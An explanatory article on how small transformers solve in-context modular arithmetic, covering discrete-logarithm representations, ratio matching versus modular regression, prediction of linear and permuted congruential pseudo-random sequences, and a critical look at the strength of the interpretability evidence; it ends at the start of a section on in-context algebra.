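
The choice of 27 as the base is a convention. Twelve numbers modulo 29 would work, including 27, and each gives a different order around the circle. The same 14 numbers have even logarithms whichever base we choose, which matters for one of the patterns below.

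Logarithms also make it easy to tell whether one input pair is a multiple of another. Two pairs with no zeros are multiples of each other exactly when they have the same ratio y/x, and the logarithm of that ratio is log y − log x. For (1, 2), this is 15 − 28 = −13, or 15 after adding 28. For (5, 10), it is 9 − 22 = −13, which is also 15. The pair (15, 1) is a multiple of (1, 2) because 15 × 2 = 30, which is 1 mod 29, and its logarithms also give 28 − 13 = 15. Once a network has the logarithms, it can rescale an answer with one addition. Given the example (1, 2) → 18, the answer to the query (5, 10) is 5 × 18. Adding the logarithms gives 22 + 25 = 47, and subtracting 28 leaves 19, the logarithm of 3.

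### Where addition comes in

Logarithms don't help with sums. For example, 18 + 24 is 13 modulo 29, and the logarithms of these three numbers are 25, 8 and 18. No simple rule gives 18 from 25 and 8. Addition is easier on a different circle, with 29 points in ordinary order, where adding 5 means moving five places. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a transformer trained on modular addition uses rotations of this kind.

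Rewriting the problem in terms of ratios shows which steps need which circle. If x is not zero and r = y/x, then

z = x(a + br) mod 29

Each example with a non-zero xᵢ therefore gives one point on a straight line, with position rᵢ = yᵢ/xᵢ and height zᵢ/xᵢ = a + brᵢ. For the task (6, 6), the example (1, 2) → 18 gives position 2 and height 18, and (3, 1) → 24 gives position 10 and height 8. The query (5, 4) has position 24. If an example had the same position, the network could reuse its height, which is called ratio matching. Otherwise it has to use modular regression, which extends the line through two examples to position 24. The height there is 5, and multiplying it by x = 5 gives the answer, 25.

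The divisions at the start and the multiplication at the end are rotations of the logarithmic circle. Extending the line also requires addition, so a network that does modular regression has to switch out of the logarithmic arrangement and probably back into it. Ratio matching doesn't require this switch, which may be why the two-layer networks manage it but mostly fail to combine examples.

### Which component does what

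He and colleagues assign each of the three skills they describe to a part of the network, but the assignments differ between an earlier version of their paper and the published one.

| Skill | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoding numbers suitably** | an attention head in the first layer | the same head |
| **Multiplying** | an attention head in the second layer | the MLPs |
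| **Adding** | the MLPs | the MLPs |

The published version describes the second-layer head of the two-layer network as copying earlier examples. That network's eight attention heads are the easiest to examine one by one.

There is a good reason to expect multiplication in the MLPs. If numbers lie on a circle, multiplying two of them means adding their angles, α and β, and

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

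An attention head only takes weighted sums, so it does not naturally multiply the coordinates of one number by those of another. An MLP is non-linear and can approximate such products.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* supports this division of labour in a simpler network, a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. The attention heads bring the two numbers together, and the MLP combines their angles. Of the 512 MLP units, 496 respond almost entirely at a single frequency when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithm, and none do when the numbers are in ordinary order. At frequency k, the numbers go round the circle k times as the logarithm runs through its full range.

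That network uses four frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, out of a range of 112 logarithms. It scores each candidate answer approximately by

Σ Aₖ cos(2πk(α + β − γ)/112)

where α and β are now the logarithms of the two inputs, γ is the logarithm of the candidate, and Aₖ is the strength of frequency k. For the right answer, α + β − γ is zero and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, some cosines are smaller. If the four strengths were equal, the right answer would score 4 and the closest wrong one about 3.1. A single circle at a low frequency separates neighbouring candidates much less clearly, so a network benefits from having several.

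### Inside the two-layer network

The first-layer head attends to the current token and the two tokens before it. Each example has three tokens, x, y and the answer z, so at the z position the head attends to one complete example. At the y position of a query, it attends to x, y and the previous example's answer.

To see what the head produces, He and colleagues kept the earlier examples in a prompt fixed and ran through all 841 possible input pairs for the next one. For each pair, they joined the head's output vectors at the x and y positions into a list of 1,024 numbers. Treating each list as a point, they then applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most. Plotting the points along the top two directions gives a two-dimensional view that keeps as much of the variation as possible.

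The picture shows a circle of circles. Each small circle contains the pairs with the same x, and a pair's position within it depends on log y. The small circles sit around a large circle in order of log x, with zero at the centre. The same pattern appears for other tasks and other positions in the prompt, and when the x and z positions, or the y and z positions, are joined.

A head can produce this shape without doing any arithmetic on x and y. Its output at the y position is a weighted sum of one vector for x and one for y, plus a fixed contribution from the previous example. If the vectors for the 28 non-zero numbers lie on a circle in logarithmic order, the sum traces a large circle as one number changes and a small circle as the other changes. The two weights must differ, because equal weights would put (1, 2) and (2, 1) at the same point. This fits a remark by He and colleagues that,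 although the embeddings are already well arranged, the network still needs this head to distinguish the same number in different positions.

The circle of circles therefore shows that the head has encoded both numbers in a form that suits multiplication, but not that the network has computed the ratio y/x, because adding two points on a circle does not subtract their angles.

The second-layer head attends to the current example and to earlier ones, and with more examples in the prompt it attends to several at once. PCA of its output also gives circles for the pairs with even log x, the only ones plotted. Here the arrangement changes with the task and with the position in the prompt, so the head's output must contain information from the earlier answers. In the earlier version of the paper, He and colleagues took this as a sign that the head rescales examples. But a head that only copied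 the examples, and left the rescaling to the MLP, would also produce task-dependent output.

### The split into even and odd logarithms

In the two-layer networks, the embeddings already have a logarithmic structure. In their three leading principal components, the numbers with even logarithms lie on one circle and those with odd logarithms on another, in separate planes with zero between them. He et al. found this split in networks trained from different random seeds, but write that they do not yet know why a model needs it.

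One possible reason is that even and odd logarithms combine like plus and minus signs when numbers are multiplied. The product of two numbers has an even logarithm if their logarithms are both even or both odd, and an odd logarithm otherwise. A network that tracks this can rule out half of the 28 non-zero answers.

The geometry fits this explanation. If the embedding contains one circle in logarithmic order and one additional direction, with value +1 for even logarithms, −1 for odd ones and 0 for the number zero, then the nonzero numbers lie on two parallel circles, with zero halfway between them. The additional direction corresponds to a frequency of 14, half of 28, at which each step in logarithmic order moves halfway around the circle. The network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* has an exact counterpart in its frequency of 56, which is half of 112.

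Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the in-context networks, and it doesn't imply that the split has to occur. Other training runs on multiplication modulo 113 ended with different frequencies, and only about 80% of random seeds produced the logarithmic mechanism.

### Inside the four-layer network

The four-layer network is harder to interpret. Its embeddings have no visible logarithmic structure, but one second-layer head again attends within three tokens and produces a circle of circles. Two other heads together resemble the second-layer head of the smaller network. He and colleagues suspect that every model that solves these tasks needs heads of this kind.

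The circles in the four-layer network go round twice before returning to their starting point. He and colleagues believe that this head combines the work that the embedding and the first-layer head share in the smaller network. If the points followed the double loop exactly, every number would land on the same spot as its negative, because their logarithms differ by 14. For example, 3 and 26 (which is −3 modulo 29) have logarithms 19 and 5. The network could not get as many answers right as it does without telling such pairs apart, so the information that separates them must lie outside the two plotted directions.

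To follow the calculation through the layers, He and colleagues turned to *cosine similarity*, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers again fixed the earlier examples, recorded a layer's output vector for each of the 841 input pairs, and computed each vector's similarity to every other. Patterns in the resulting 841 × 841 grid show which input pairs the layer treats alike.

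| Network | Layer | Input pairs with similar vectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Four layers** | third | pairs with the same ratio y/x |
| **Four layers** | last, after 2 examples | nearly all pairs, except those whose ratio matches an example |
| **Four layers** | last, after many examples | pairs with the same value of ax + by |
| **Two layers** | first | pairs with the same ratio y/x |
| **Two layers** | second | the pattern of ratio matching |

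The grouping by ratio is the best evidence in this set that the networks divide y by x. Pairs with the same ratio usually have different answers, so the grouping is not a by-product of the answers. For example, in the task (2, 6), which He and colleagues used for these measurements, (1, 2) gives 14 and (5, 10) gives 12. He and colleagues credit the division in the four-layer network to the MLP that follows the circle-of-circles head. They also found that the activity of MLP units in both networks varies very regularly with x and y.

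The vectors that group by ratio are at the z positions, where the network has just read a complete example. This suggests a simple mechanism for ratio matching, in which each example carries a label for its ratio, the network computes the query's ratio at the y position, and an attention head in a later layer gives a high weight to the examples whose label matches. The labels would be just as useful for modular regression, because each example's position on the line is its ratio.

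### From matching ratios to grouping by answer

After two examples, the last layer of the four-layer network produces almost identical vectors for every query whose ratio matches neither example. If the two examples are independent and contain no zeros, 56 of the 841 input pairs match one of them, so the other 785 get practically the same vector. The network seems to have a common "no match" state for these queries and can only guess their answers.

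If the network followed one rule throughout the prompt, adding pairs of examples and rescaling the sum, then after two examples it would respond differently to a third group of queries, the multiples of (x₁ + x₂, y₁ + y₂). He and colleagues mention only the ratios of the two examples. If their description is complete, the network does not combine examples when it has only two, and it changes method later in the prompt.

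After 16 examples, queries with the same value of ax + by now have similar vectors, whatever their ratios. For the task (2, 6), the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 1) both give 14, so they would fall into the same group. He and colleagues call this grouping a signature of modular regression.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because ax + by is the correct answer. The network turns the last layer's vector at the y position directly into scores for the 29 possible answers, so two queries that get the same confident answer will tend to have similar vectors. Any network that solved the task would show this pattern in its last layer, whether it had stored the task (2, 6) and looked it up or first worked out a and b. The pattern therefore adds little to the test on the full grid of queries.

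The steps between the ratios and the answer would give more informative evidence. A network that extends a line through its examples should represent the height, z/x = a + br, before it multiplies by x. Queries with the same height but different answers would then have similar vectors in some middle layer. Within a single task, height depends only on the ratio, so grouping by height would look the same as grouping by ratio. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to compare vectors across prompts for different tasks.

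### What happens with fewer training tasks

He and colleagues compared the first-layer head in a network trained on 512 tasks with the corresponding heads in networks trained on 256 and 128 tasks, all with a data fraction of 0.6. The networks trained on 256 and 128 tasks could not solve unseen tasks. As the number of training tasks fell, the regular attention pattern broke up into a mosaic and the circles lost their shape.

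The comparison links the circles to the ability to solve unseen tasks, but a network may need them even to answer new input pairs on its training tasks. This also requires multiplication, because the network must compute ax and by for coefficients it has stored, and logarithmic circles would help with that. A network that has only memorized its tables of answers doesn't need them.

Two-layer networks can't separate these cases, because they skip the phase of in-distribution generalization. A six-layer network that generalizes to new input pairs but not to new tasks would be a better comparison. If it had the circles, they would be a sign of multiplication in general, and lookup and the general method would have to differ in some other way. If it had no circles, the evidence linking them to generalization on unseen tasks would be stronger.

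### How strong is the evidence?

Most of this evidence is correlational. It shows that certain vectors form patterns in networks with certain abilities, not that the networks use those patterns to compute their answers. He and colleagues believe that the heads without circles are not essential, but they leave a careful check to future work. One could switch heads off one at a time and measure accuracy on unseen tasks. One could also rotate the part of an example's vector that encodes its answer by 15 places on the logarithmic circle. If the network uses that circle for ratio matching, its answers to matching queries should double.

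*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025) comes closer to this standard on a related problem, in which a model has to infer from examples which number k to add to a new input. It first uses a method based on function vectors to identify three of the model's 1,024 heads that account for most of its performance on the task. It then analyzes the geometry of those heads and finds that six dimensions encode k. Four of them track its last digit with sines and cosines, and two track its overall size. Choosing heads by their contribution before looking at their geometry avoids picking a head because its plot is attractive.

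The plots also leave out much of what the networks compute. In the figures He and colleagues report, the four leading principal components seem to account for about 50% of the variation in the attention outputs of the first layer and 30% in the second, but only about 10% and 12% for the MLP outputs. The remaining variation could still be structured, because a network that used every frequency of the logarithmic circle would need 27 directions, and four of them would capture only part of the pattern. But it could equally come from memorized answers or another method.

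The evidence is weakest for addition, the skill that separates modular regression from ratio matching. In the earlier version of the paper, He and colleagues searched the MLPs for signals like those earlier researchers had found in networks trained on modular addition, but found nothing conclusive. They also saw no obvious signals in the normalization layers, which rescale the vectors between steps. The published version attributes addition to the MLPs, but the pattern of similar vectors for equal ax + by shows only that the sum is computed somewhere before the end of the network.

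A network can also seem to lack structure because its inputs were analyzed in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* responded to earlier studies that found no simple structure in networks trained on multiplication. Those studies kept the numbers in ordinary order, and in that order the embedding of the network trained modulo 113 looks nearly uniform across all frequencies. In logarithmic order, four frequencies stand out. The addition step of modular regression and the apparently unstructured embeddings of the four-layer network may also have a clear form in an arrangement that nobody has tried.

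Even clear patterns can mislead researchers about which algorithm a network uses. Zhong et al. described two methods for modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza, in networks with different kinds of attention. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja et al. compared hundreds of trained networks and argue that both kinds use the same algorithm. They studied all the neurons that belong to one representation as a group, rather than interpreting neurons and weights individually. In the in-context setting, the labels "ratio matching" and "modular regression" rest partly on similar plots from a handful of networks, so a larger comparison could change the distinction between them too.

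## Can models predict sequences in which each number is a linear function of the last?

In the two-variable task, x and y are random numbers. In a *linear congruential generator*, each output becomes the next input. The generator is a rule

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + c mod m

with a fixed multiplier a and a fixed increment c. From a starting number x₀ it produces a sequence that looks random, and computers use such rules, often as one part of a longer procedure, to make pseudo-random numbers. A network that reads the start of such a sequence faces much the same problem as before, because it has to infer two hidden coefficients from its prompt. The rule is even a special case of ax + by, with y always 1 and c in the role of b.

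Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on these sequences in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* Two of them, Doshi and He, had also worked on the two-variable task. Unlike in that task, the inputs here are not random, so a sequence has patterns that a network can exploit, and the modulus m can be composite or unknown.

Three consecutive numbers are usually enough to find a and c. Subtracting one step from the next gives x₂ − x₁ = a(x₁ − x₀). If x₁ − x₀ has an inverse modulo m, this yields a, and then c = x₁ − ax₀. For example, if a sequence begins 1, 8, 11 and m = 16, the differences are 7 and 3. The inverse of 7 is 7, because 7 × 7 = 49 leaves remainder 1, so a = 3 × 7 = 21 ≡ 5 and c = 8 − 5 = 3. The trained networks needed many more than three numbers because they learned a different method.

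### Which sequences the test contains

A generator repeats after at most m steps, and many repeat much sooner. The number of steps before it repeats is its *period*. With m = 16, the rule 5x + 3 runs through all 16 numbers, while 7x + 2 started at 1 alternates between 1 and 9. A network can predict a sequence with a short period by copying earlier numbers, without learning anything about the rule.

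Tao and colleagues therefore tested their networks only on sequences with the longest possible period, m. Hull and Dobell showed in 1962 that a generator has this period exactly when the increment c shares no factor with m, a − 1 is divisible by every prime factor of m, and a − 1 is divisible by 4 if m is. These conditions also guarantee that x₁ − x₀ has an inverse, so three numbers suffice for every test sequence.

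The conditions make the test harder to pass by copying, but they also limit which generators it covers. When m is a power of two, every test multiplier leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the results do not cover other multipliers. For m = 2,048, 512 multipliers and 1,024 increments qualify, but for m = 2,352 only 28 multipliers do. For a prime modulus such as 29, the only full-period multiplier is 1, so the generator just adds c each time. The test therefore suits composite moduli, while the two-variable experiments need a prime modulus.

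In the experiments with a fixed modulus, Tao and colleagues chose 64 multipliers and 64 increments at random and used them only for testing. They trained the network on 100,000 sequences with other multipliers and increments, random starting numbers and a mixture of periods. Each number was one token, and the network predicted the next number at every position.

### How a network can predict by looking back

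With m fixed at 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to predict the test sequences. It did so by using the binary digits of the numbers. The small generator 5x + 3 mod 16 shows why these digits help:

| | Values along the sequence | Repeats after |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 | 16 steps |
| **Eights digit** | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 16 steps |
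| **Fours digit** | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 8 steps |
| **Twos digit** | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 4 steps |
| **Ones digit** | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 2 steps |

Lower binary digits repeat sooner because the lowest k digits of a number are its remainder modulo 2ᵏ, which follows a smaller generator with the same a and c but modulus 2ᵏ. This smaller generator also meets Hull and Dobell's conditions, so it repeats after exactly 2ᵏ steps.

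A number therefore has the same lowest k binary digits as the number 2ᵏ places before it. Suppose a network has seen the first eight numbers, which start with 1 and end with 14, and must predict the ninth, which is 9 (1001 in binary). The number four places earlier is 5 (0101), which has the same last two digits. The number eight places earlier is 1 (0001), which has the same last three. The next digit up always changes, because it takes twice as many steps to repeat, so the network can find all four digits by copying the last three from eight places earlier and flipping the first.

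Tao and colleagues describe the network's method in three steps:

1. It represents each number by its digits.
2. It looks back 2ᵏ places, for the largest k the sequence so far allows, and copies the lowest k digits.
3. It predicts the higher digits from the simpler sequence that remains when it takes only every 2ᵏ-th number.

Accuracy along the sequence should then climb in steps, because a network can look back 2ᵏ places only once it has seen that many numbers. Accuracy did jump at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and at each jump the network began to predict more digits correctly. The overall accuracy equalled the product of the accuracies on the 11 digits.

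The same approach works for other composite moduli. For example, the remainders modulo 4 and modulo 3 identify each number below 12, so 7 can be written as the pair (3, 1) in what is called a *residue number system*. For m = 7,776, which is 2⁵ × 3⁵, each number splits into five binary digits and five base-3 digits, and a network can copy the lowest base-3 digits by looking back 3, 9 or 27 places. One layer with one head was enough for this modulus too.

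### What the network's parts do

The embeddings already encode each number's binary digits. In the one-layer network, the first principal component separates even numbers from odd ones, and the second and third group numbers by their remainder modulo 4. Numbers that share more low digits have more similar embeddings. The attention head gives its highest weight to the number 2ᵏ places back, for the largest possible k, and its second highest to the number 2ᵏ⁻¹ places back. It also gives smaller weights to other earlier numbers.

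Tao and colleagues tested these roles by removing attention links from the network. When they kept only the strongest link for each prediction, the network could still copy the lowest k digits but could no longer predict the higher ones. Keeping the two strongest links improved the copying, but predictions of the higher digits remained poor. The faint links must therefore supply what the network needs for the higher digits. These interventions give stronger evidence than the mostly correlational results for the two-variable networks.

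The MLP then computes the answer from the collected information. Each of its units activates at regular intervals as the correct answer varies, and so raises the scores of a set of evenly spaced answers. These contributions add up at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere, much as several cosines together single out one product in a network that multiplies.

It is less clear how the network computes the higher digits, and a calculation shows that the two strongest links could in principle have been enough. Take every second number of the example sequence: 1, 11, 5, 15, 9 and so on. Each is 10 more than the last, modulo 16. More generally, for full-period sequences modulo a power of two,

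xₜ = 2xₜ₋ᵣ − xₜ₋₂ᵣ

holds for the lowest 2k + 2 digits when r = 2ᵏ. This is because over r steps the sequence follows a linear rule with multiplier aʳ, which differs from 1 by a multiple of 2ᵏ⁺², and the numbers r steps apart differ by a multiple of 2ᵏ. For m = 2,048, r = 32 gives all 11 digits. A network at positions 64 to 127 attends most to exactly the two numbers in this formula, 32 and 64 places back, yet the masked network could not predict the higher digits from them.

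A model could also use the formula to solve these sequences without finding a or c. As in modular regression, the formula is a weighted sum of earlier answers, and here the weights are 2 and −1 for every task and query.

### When the modulus is unknown

In the harder version, Tao and colleagues trained the network on many moduli and tested it on moduli left out of training. The training moduli ranged from the sequence length to 1.2 times the largest test modulus. About 400,000 sequences were enough. Accuracy depended mostly on the number of different moduli and little on the number of multipliers and increments per modulus. For a test modulus m, training on about m/4 moduli worked well, or roughly 512 for m = 2,048.

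One layer was no longer enough, and accuracy fell sharply in networks with fewer than three layers at test moduli of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384. Widening the networks helped only marginally, but using two attention heads instead of one improved accuracy greatly. Tao and colleagues tried four learning rates and four weight decays for each depth and width, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the shallow networks' low accuracy than in the two-variable experiments, where He and colleagues tuned only the two-layer networks. Tao and colleagues leave open whether shallower networks cannot carry out the method or merely fail to learn it.

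They analysed a four-layer network, which they tested on the moduli 2,048 = 2¹¹, 1,800 = 2³ × 3² × 5² and 2,352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7². The network needs the modulus to choose the right digits, and it estimates it from the largest number so far. One head in the first layer attends only to the largest numbers in the sequence. For a sequence with m = 2,048, the head's output was most similar to the embedding of 2,033. This is about what one would expect, since the largest of 256 random numbers below 2,048 averages about 2,040.

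To confirm the head's role, they replaced its output with the one it gave for a sequence with the same a, c and x₀ but modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Replacing the output of other heads sometimes disrupted the predictions but never changed them in this way.

Other heads in the first layer prepare digits for several possible moduli at once. One groups numbers by their remainder modulo 14, another modulo 4 and a third modulo 3. Tao and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and measured the effect on the predicted digits. Without the modulo-14 head, the network could no longer predict the base-7 digits for m = 2,352, and its accuracy on the other digits fell but stayed above chance. Without the modulo-3 head, it lost most of its accuracy on the base-3 digits for m = 1,800 but little on the digits in bases 2 and 5. For m = 2,048, where base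 3 is irrelevant, removing this head improved some predictions.

If the modulus is 2,048, an estimate of 2,033 would give the network entirely different digits, because 2,033 = 19 × 107. Tao and colleagues hypothesize that the network could correct the estimate using the lowest five binary digits. If these repeat every 32 steps, the modulus is probably a multiple of 32. Dividing 2,033 by 32 gives about 63.5, which rounds to 64, and 64 × 32 = 2,048. There is some evidence that the network changes which earlier numbers it attends to depending on the modulus. One second-layer head attended to numbers at distances that were multiples of 4 for m = 2,048 and multiples of 14 for m = 2,352. The researchers say it is unclear here too how the network calculates the higher digits.

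### Copying first, the rule later

The networks learned these sequences in two stages. In a six-layer network trained on many moduli, accuracy rose early on training sequences whose period was shorter than the prompt, which the network can solve by copying the number from one period earlier. Accuracy on sequences with longer periods rose abruptly, much later, at the same time as accuracy on the unseen moduli.

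This resembles grokking, but at least part of the delay comes from averaging over easy and hard sequences in the mixed data. Tao and colleagues trained one network only on sequences with short periods and another only on sequences with periods longer than 512, the length of the prompt. The first never generalized, but the second did, and its accuracy on training and test sequences rose together, without the delay. The short-period sequences therefore appear to contribute nothing to the general method.

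The fixed-modulus networks also generalized abruptly, at about the time that their accuracy on the training sequences approached 100%.

This experiment has no exact counterpart in the two-variable task, where a network cannot solve any sequence by copying from one period earlier. The closest equivalent is looking up the task among stored ones. Filtering the prompts cannot remove this shortcut, because every training prompt comes from a task the network could store.

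### Larger moduli

One token per number is impractical for a large modulus, so Tao and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 256 for the larger experiments, lowest digit first. A number below 2³² then takes four tokens. With the modulus fixed, they trained two-layer networks on every pairing of 1,024 multipliers with 1,024 increments, using one sequence of 512 numbers for each pair. They tested on 512 other multipliers and 64 other increments, so neither coefficient of a test sequence had appeared in training. In the two-variable task, by contrast, an unseen task usually shares a coefficient with a training task.

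The networks succeeded up to m = 2³². This modulus has 2⁶¹ full-period generators, and the training set contained about one in two trillion of them, whereas the two-variable networks needed about 30% of the possible tasks. But only one of five networks at this size reached 100% accuracy and kept it, and the number of examples needed differed between random seeds even at m = 2²⁰.

The number of examples needed for 100% accuracy, judged by the best of five runs, grew roughly as m^(1/4), so it is about 16 times larger for m = 2³² than for m = 2¹⁶. Copying digits from earlier numbers can explain only a small part of this accuracy. In a sequence of 512 numbers, the largest useful power of two to look back is 256 numbers, which gives eight of the 32 binary digits, or nine counting the one that always changes. Extrapolating from two earlier numbers would need about √m examples, or 65,536 for m =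 2³². The networks must therefore combine more than two earlier numbers or use a method nobody has described.

Predicting sequences with unseen moduli took much more compute. The largest network had six layers and about 76 million weights, trained on 32,768 moduli for 85 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and reached test moduli of up to 2¹⁶. Tao and colleagues also used an easier measure of success, the number of examples needed for 60% accuracy. That number grew as m^0.24 to m^0.33. The gap between 2³² for a known modulus and 2¹⁶ for unseen moduli therefore understates how much harder the task is when the modulus is unknown. The range of learning rates and weight decays that worked narrowed as the modulus grew.

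The base used to write the input numbers also affects how many examples the network needs. It needed fewer for moduli that are powers of two when the numbers were written in base 256 = 2⁸, and fewer for powers of three when they were written in base 243 = 3⁵. In both cases, the digits that repeat soonest can be read directly from the tokens.

### Scrambled sequences

*Permuted congruential generators*, the family behind the default random numbers in the programming library NumPy, hide the linear rule. They keep a state sₜ that follows a linear congruential generator, and output only a scrambled part of it. One version works as follows on an 8-digit state such as 10110010:

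1. It combines the two halves, 1011 and 0010, with the operation XOR, which gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 1001.
2. It reads the first two digits of the state, 10, as the number 2.
3. It rotates the result by two places to the right, which gives the output 0110.

The network sees only the outputs, so it can no longer copy the low digits of the state directly.

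Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on four types of generator, with states of up to 22 binary digits and outputs half that length. They tested on multipliers and increments that were not in the training data. For states of 16 digits, a network trained on one type was almost perfectly accurate after 128 examples in the prompt. A network trained on all four types had to infer the scrambling from the prompt and was over 90% accurate after 512 examples. Its middle layers produced clearly different vectors for the different types after 128 examples. Even when the output was only the first digit of a 16-digit state, a network trained on that case predicted it correctly 95% of the time after 256 examples.

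Accuracy again rose in steps at powers of two, so some of the repetition survives the scrambling, though Tao and Barkeshli did not study what form it takes. Reaching 90% accuracy took about ½√m examples, which is 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². They contrast this with m^(1/4) for the unscrambled generators, but the comparison is rough because that figure is for 100% accuracy and the growth rate for scrambled sequences depends on the criterion. When the criterion was instead a fixed multiple of the accuracy of random guessing, the number of examples needed grew only as about m^0.33.

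The training set again affected the kind of solution the models learned. As Tao and Barkeshli added combinations of multiplier and increment, accuracy fell early in the training sequences and rose later in the test sequences. He et al. saw a similar trade-off as they added tasks.

### Starting with smaller moduli

Training directly on scrambled sequences with m = 2²⁰ did not work within the 75,000 steps that Tao and Barkeshli allowed. The loss hardly fell, and accuracy at the 640th position stayed at about 4%. They overcame this with a *curriculum*, which means training on easier problems before harder ones. It had two parts:

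- **Pretrained start:** the network began with the weights of one trained on a smaller modulus.
- **Mixing:** at first, 1% of the training sequences came from a smaller modulus, and this share decayed to zero.

Starting from a pretrained network brought most of the benefit. Mixing alone only partly solved the problem at m = 2²⁰. At m = 2¹⁸, mixing alone removed the long stagnation and allowed a wider range of learning rates. Surprisingly, a small share of sequences with m = 2¹⁶ helped even when the network did not learn to predict them.

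| Modulus | Starting weights | Accuracy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁸ | random | 99.1% | 512 |
| 2²⁰ | from 2¹⁸ | 97.0% | 640 |
| 2²² | from 2²⁰ | 92.6% | 1,279 |

Tao and Barkeshli call the curriculum a necessity at large moduli. Their results show only that networks need it to succeed within a fixed amount of training, since nobody trained the failing networks long enough to see whether they would eventually learn.

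The embeddings suggest why the head start helps. In networks trained on the rotating version, the two leading principal components group the outputs by their number of zero digits and their number of separate runs of zeros, neither of which changes under rotation. The same grouping appears at every modulus, so a network that has learned it for small numbers can reuse it for larger ones. When Tao and Barkeshli tracked training, the embeddings settled first and the deeper layers changed quickly afterwards.

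This probably would not work for the two-variable task. The order of the discrete logarithms depends on the prime, so weights from a network trained on a smaller prime would give the wrong order.

### Why the two tasks lead to different algorithms

The modulus accounts for much of the difference in representation between the two studies. The networks that looked back by a power of two relied on lower digits that repeat sooner, which numbers modulo a prime don't have. The networks that used the discrete logarithm could not have done so modulo 8, 16 or any higher power of two, because no single base has powers that run through all the odd numbers.

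The order of the inputs also matters. In a generator with a fixed modulus, the distances to the useful earlier numbers depend only on position, so one head can find them without comparing values. In the two-variable task, the network must first compute and match ratios. This may be why one layer is enough for the generator, while the two-variable task needs at least two. With an unknown modulus, the network has to estimate m before it can determine how far back to look, which may explain the third layer. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) also contains a proof that a one-layer transformer can simulate a linear congruential generator, but the coefficients are built into the construction rather than inferred by the network.

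Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, studied a problem that lies between the two. Each number depends on the last two,

qₜ = a₁qₜ₋₁ + a₂qₜ₋₂ mod 127

so the function is the two-variable one, the modulus is prime, and the outputs become inputs again. The pool of rules was small and the tests used the same rules with new starting values, so the results concern seen tasks only. A two-layer network trained on all rules at once learned only two of them, and none of the larger networks learned four. When Chen and colleagues added the rules one at a time, two-layer networks reached five rules and four-layer networks ten.

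These numbers are far below the 256 tasks that He and colleagues' networks learned together. Batch design may be one reason, since Chen and colleagues shuffled sequences from all the rules, and He and colleagues could not train their networks on independently drawn batches. The larger prime may also have made the problem harder. Adding a label before each number to tell the network which rule applied raised the limit to ten rules for two layers and 20 for four, so much of the difficulty lies in identifying the rule.

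Chen and colleagues also tested whether the networks continue a rule from recent numbers or recognize the sequence from its beginning. They gave networks trained on two rules a random opening followed by a short stretch that obeyed one of them, and the networks predicted the next number correctly at least 98% of the time. A linear classifier could identify the active rule from the second layer but not from the first. These networks therefore represent internally which rule is active, but with only two rules they may have stored both, so the result does not show that networks that solve unseen tasks do the same.

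## What do models learn when the symbols have no fixed meaning?

In the tasks so far, a token means the same thing in every prompt. Because the token for 5 always stands for 5, a network can learn a useful embedding for it once and reuse it, as the two-layer networks of He and colleagues did by arranging the number embeddings on circles. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) instead writes arithmetic facts in letters and reassigns their meanings for every prompt, so a letter that stands for 0 in one prompt can stand for 3 in the next. A network can tell what a letter stands for only from how it combines with the others.

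### Groups written in letters

A *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. In addition modulo 5, the elements are 0 to 4, and combining 3 with 4 gives 2. The operation must be associative, meaning (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z). One element, the *identity*, must leave every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Every element also needs an inverse that combines with it to give the identity, as 2 does for 3. Addition modulo n gives the *cyclic group* Cₙ. The *dihedral group* Dₙ consists of the 2n rotations and reflections of a regular n-sided polygon, and the result of combining two of them can depend on their order.

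Here is how the five elements of C₅ might appear in two prompts:

| Element | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First prompt** | k | d | m | b | f |
| **Second prompt** | b | p | k | a | d |

The fact 1 + 2 = 3 reads "dm=b" in the first prompt and "pk=a" in the second.

The main network had four layers, eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each training prompt contained 200 facts, or about 1,000 tokens, written with 16 letters, an equals sign and a comma. The facts came from the cyclic groups C₃ to C₁₀ and the dihedral groups D₃, D₄ and D₅, which have six, eight and ten elements. A prompt could mix several groups, each with its own letters.

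The changing letters make it impractical to store whole tables of answers. There are about 29 billion ways to assign 16 letters to the ten elements of C₁₀, and they produce about 7 billion different tables. The networks usually converged within 75,000 steps of 128 prompts, or fewer than 10 million in total, so nearly every table for C₁₀ was new to them. A network could still store the 11 groups and work out which letter stands for which element.

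### Accuracy when copying is impossible

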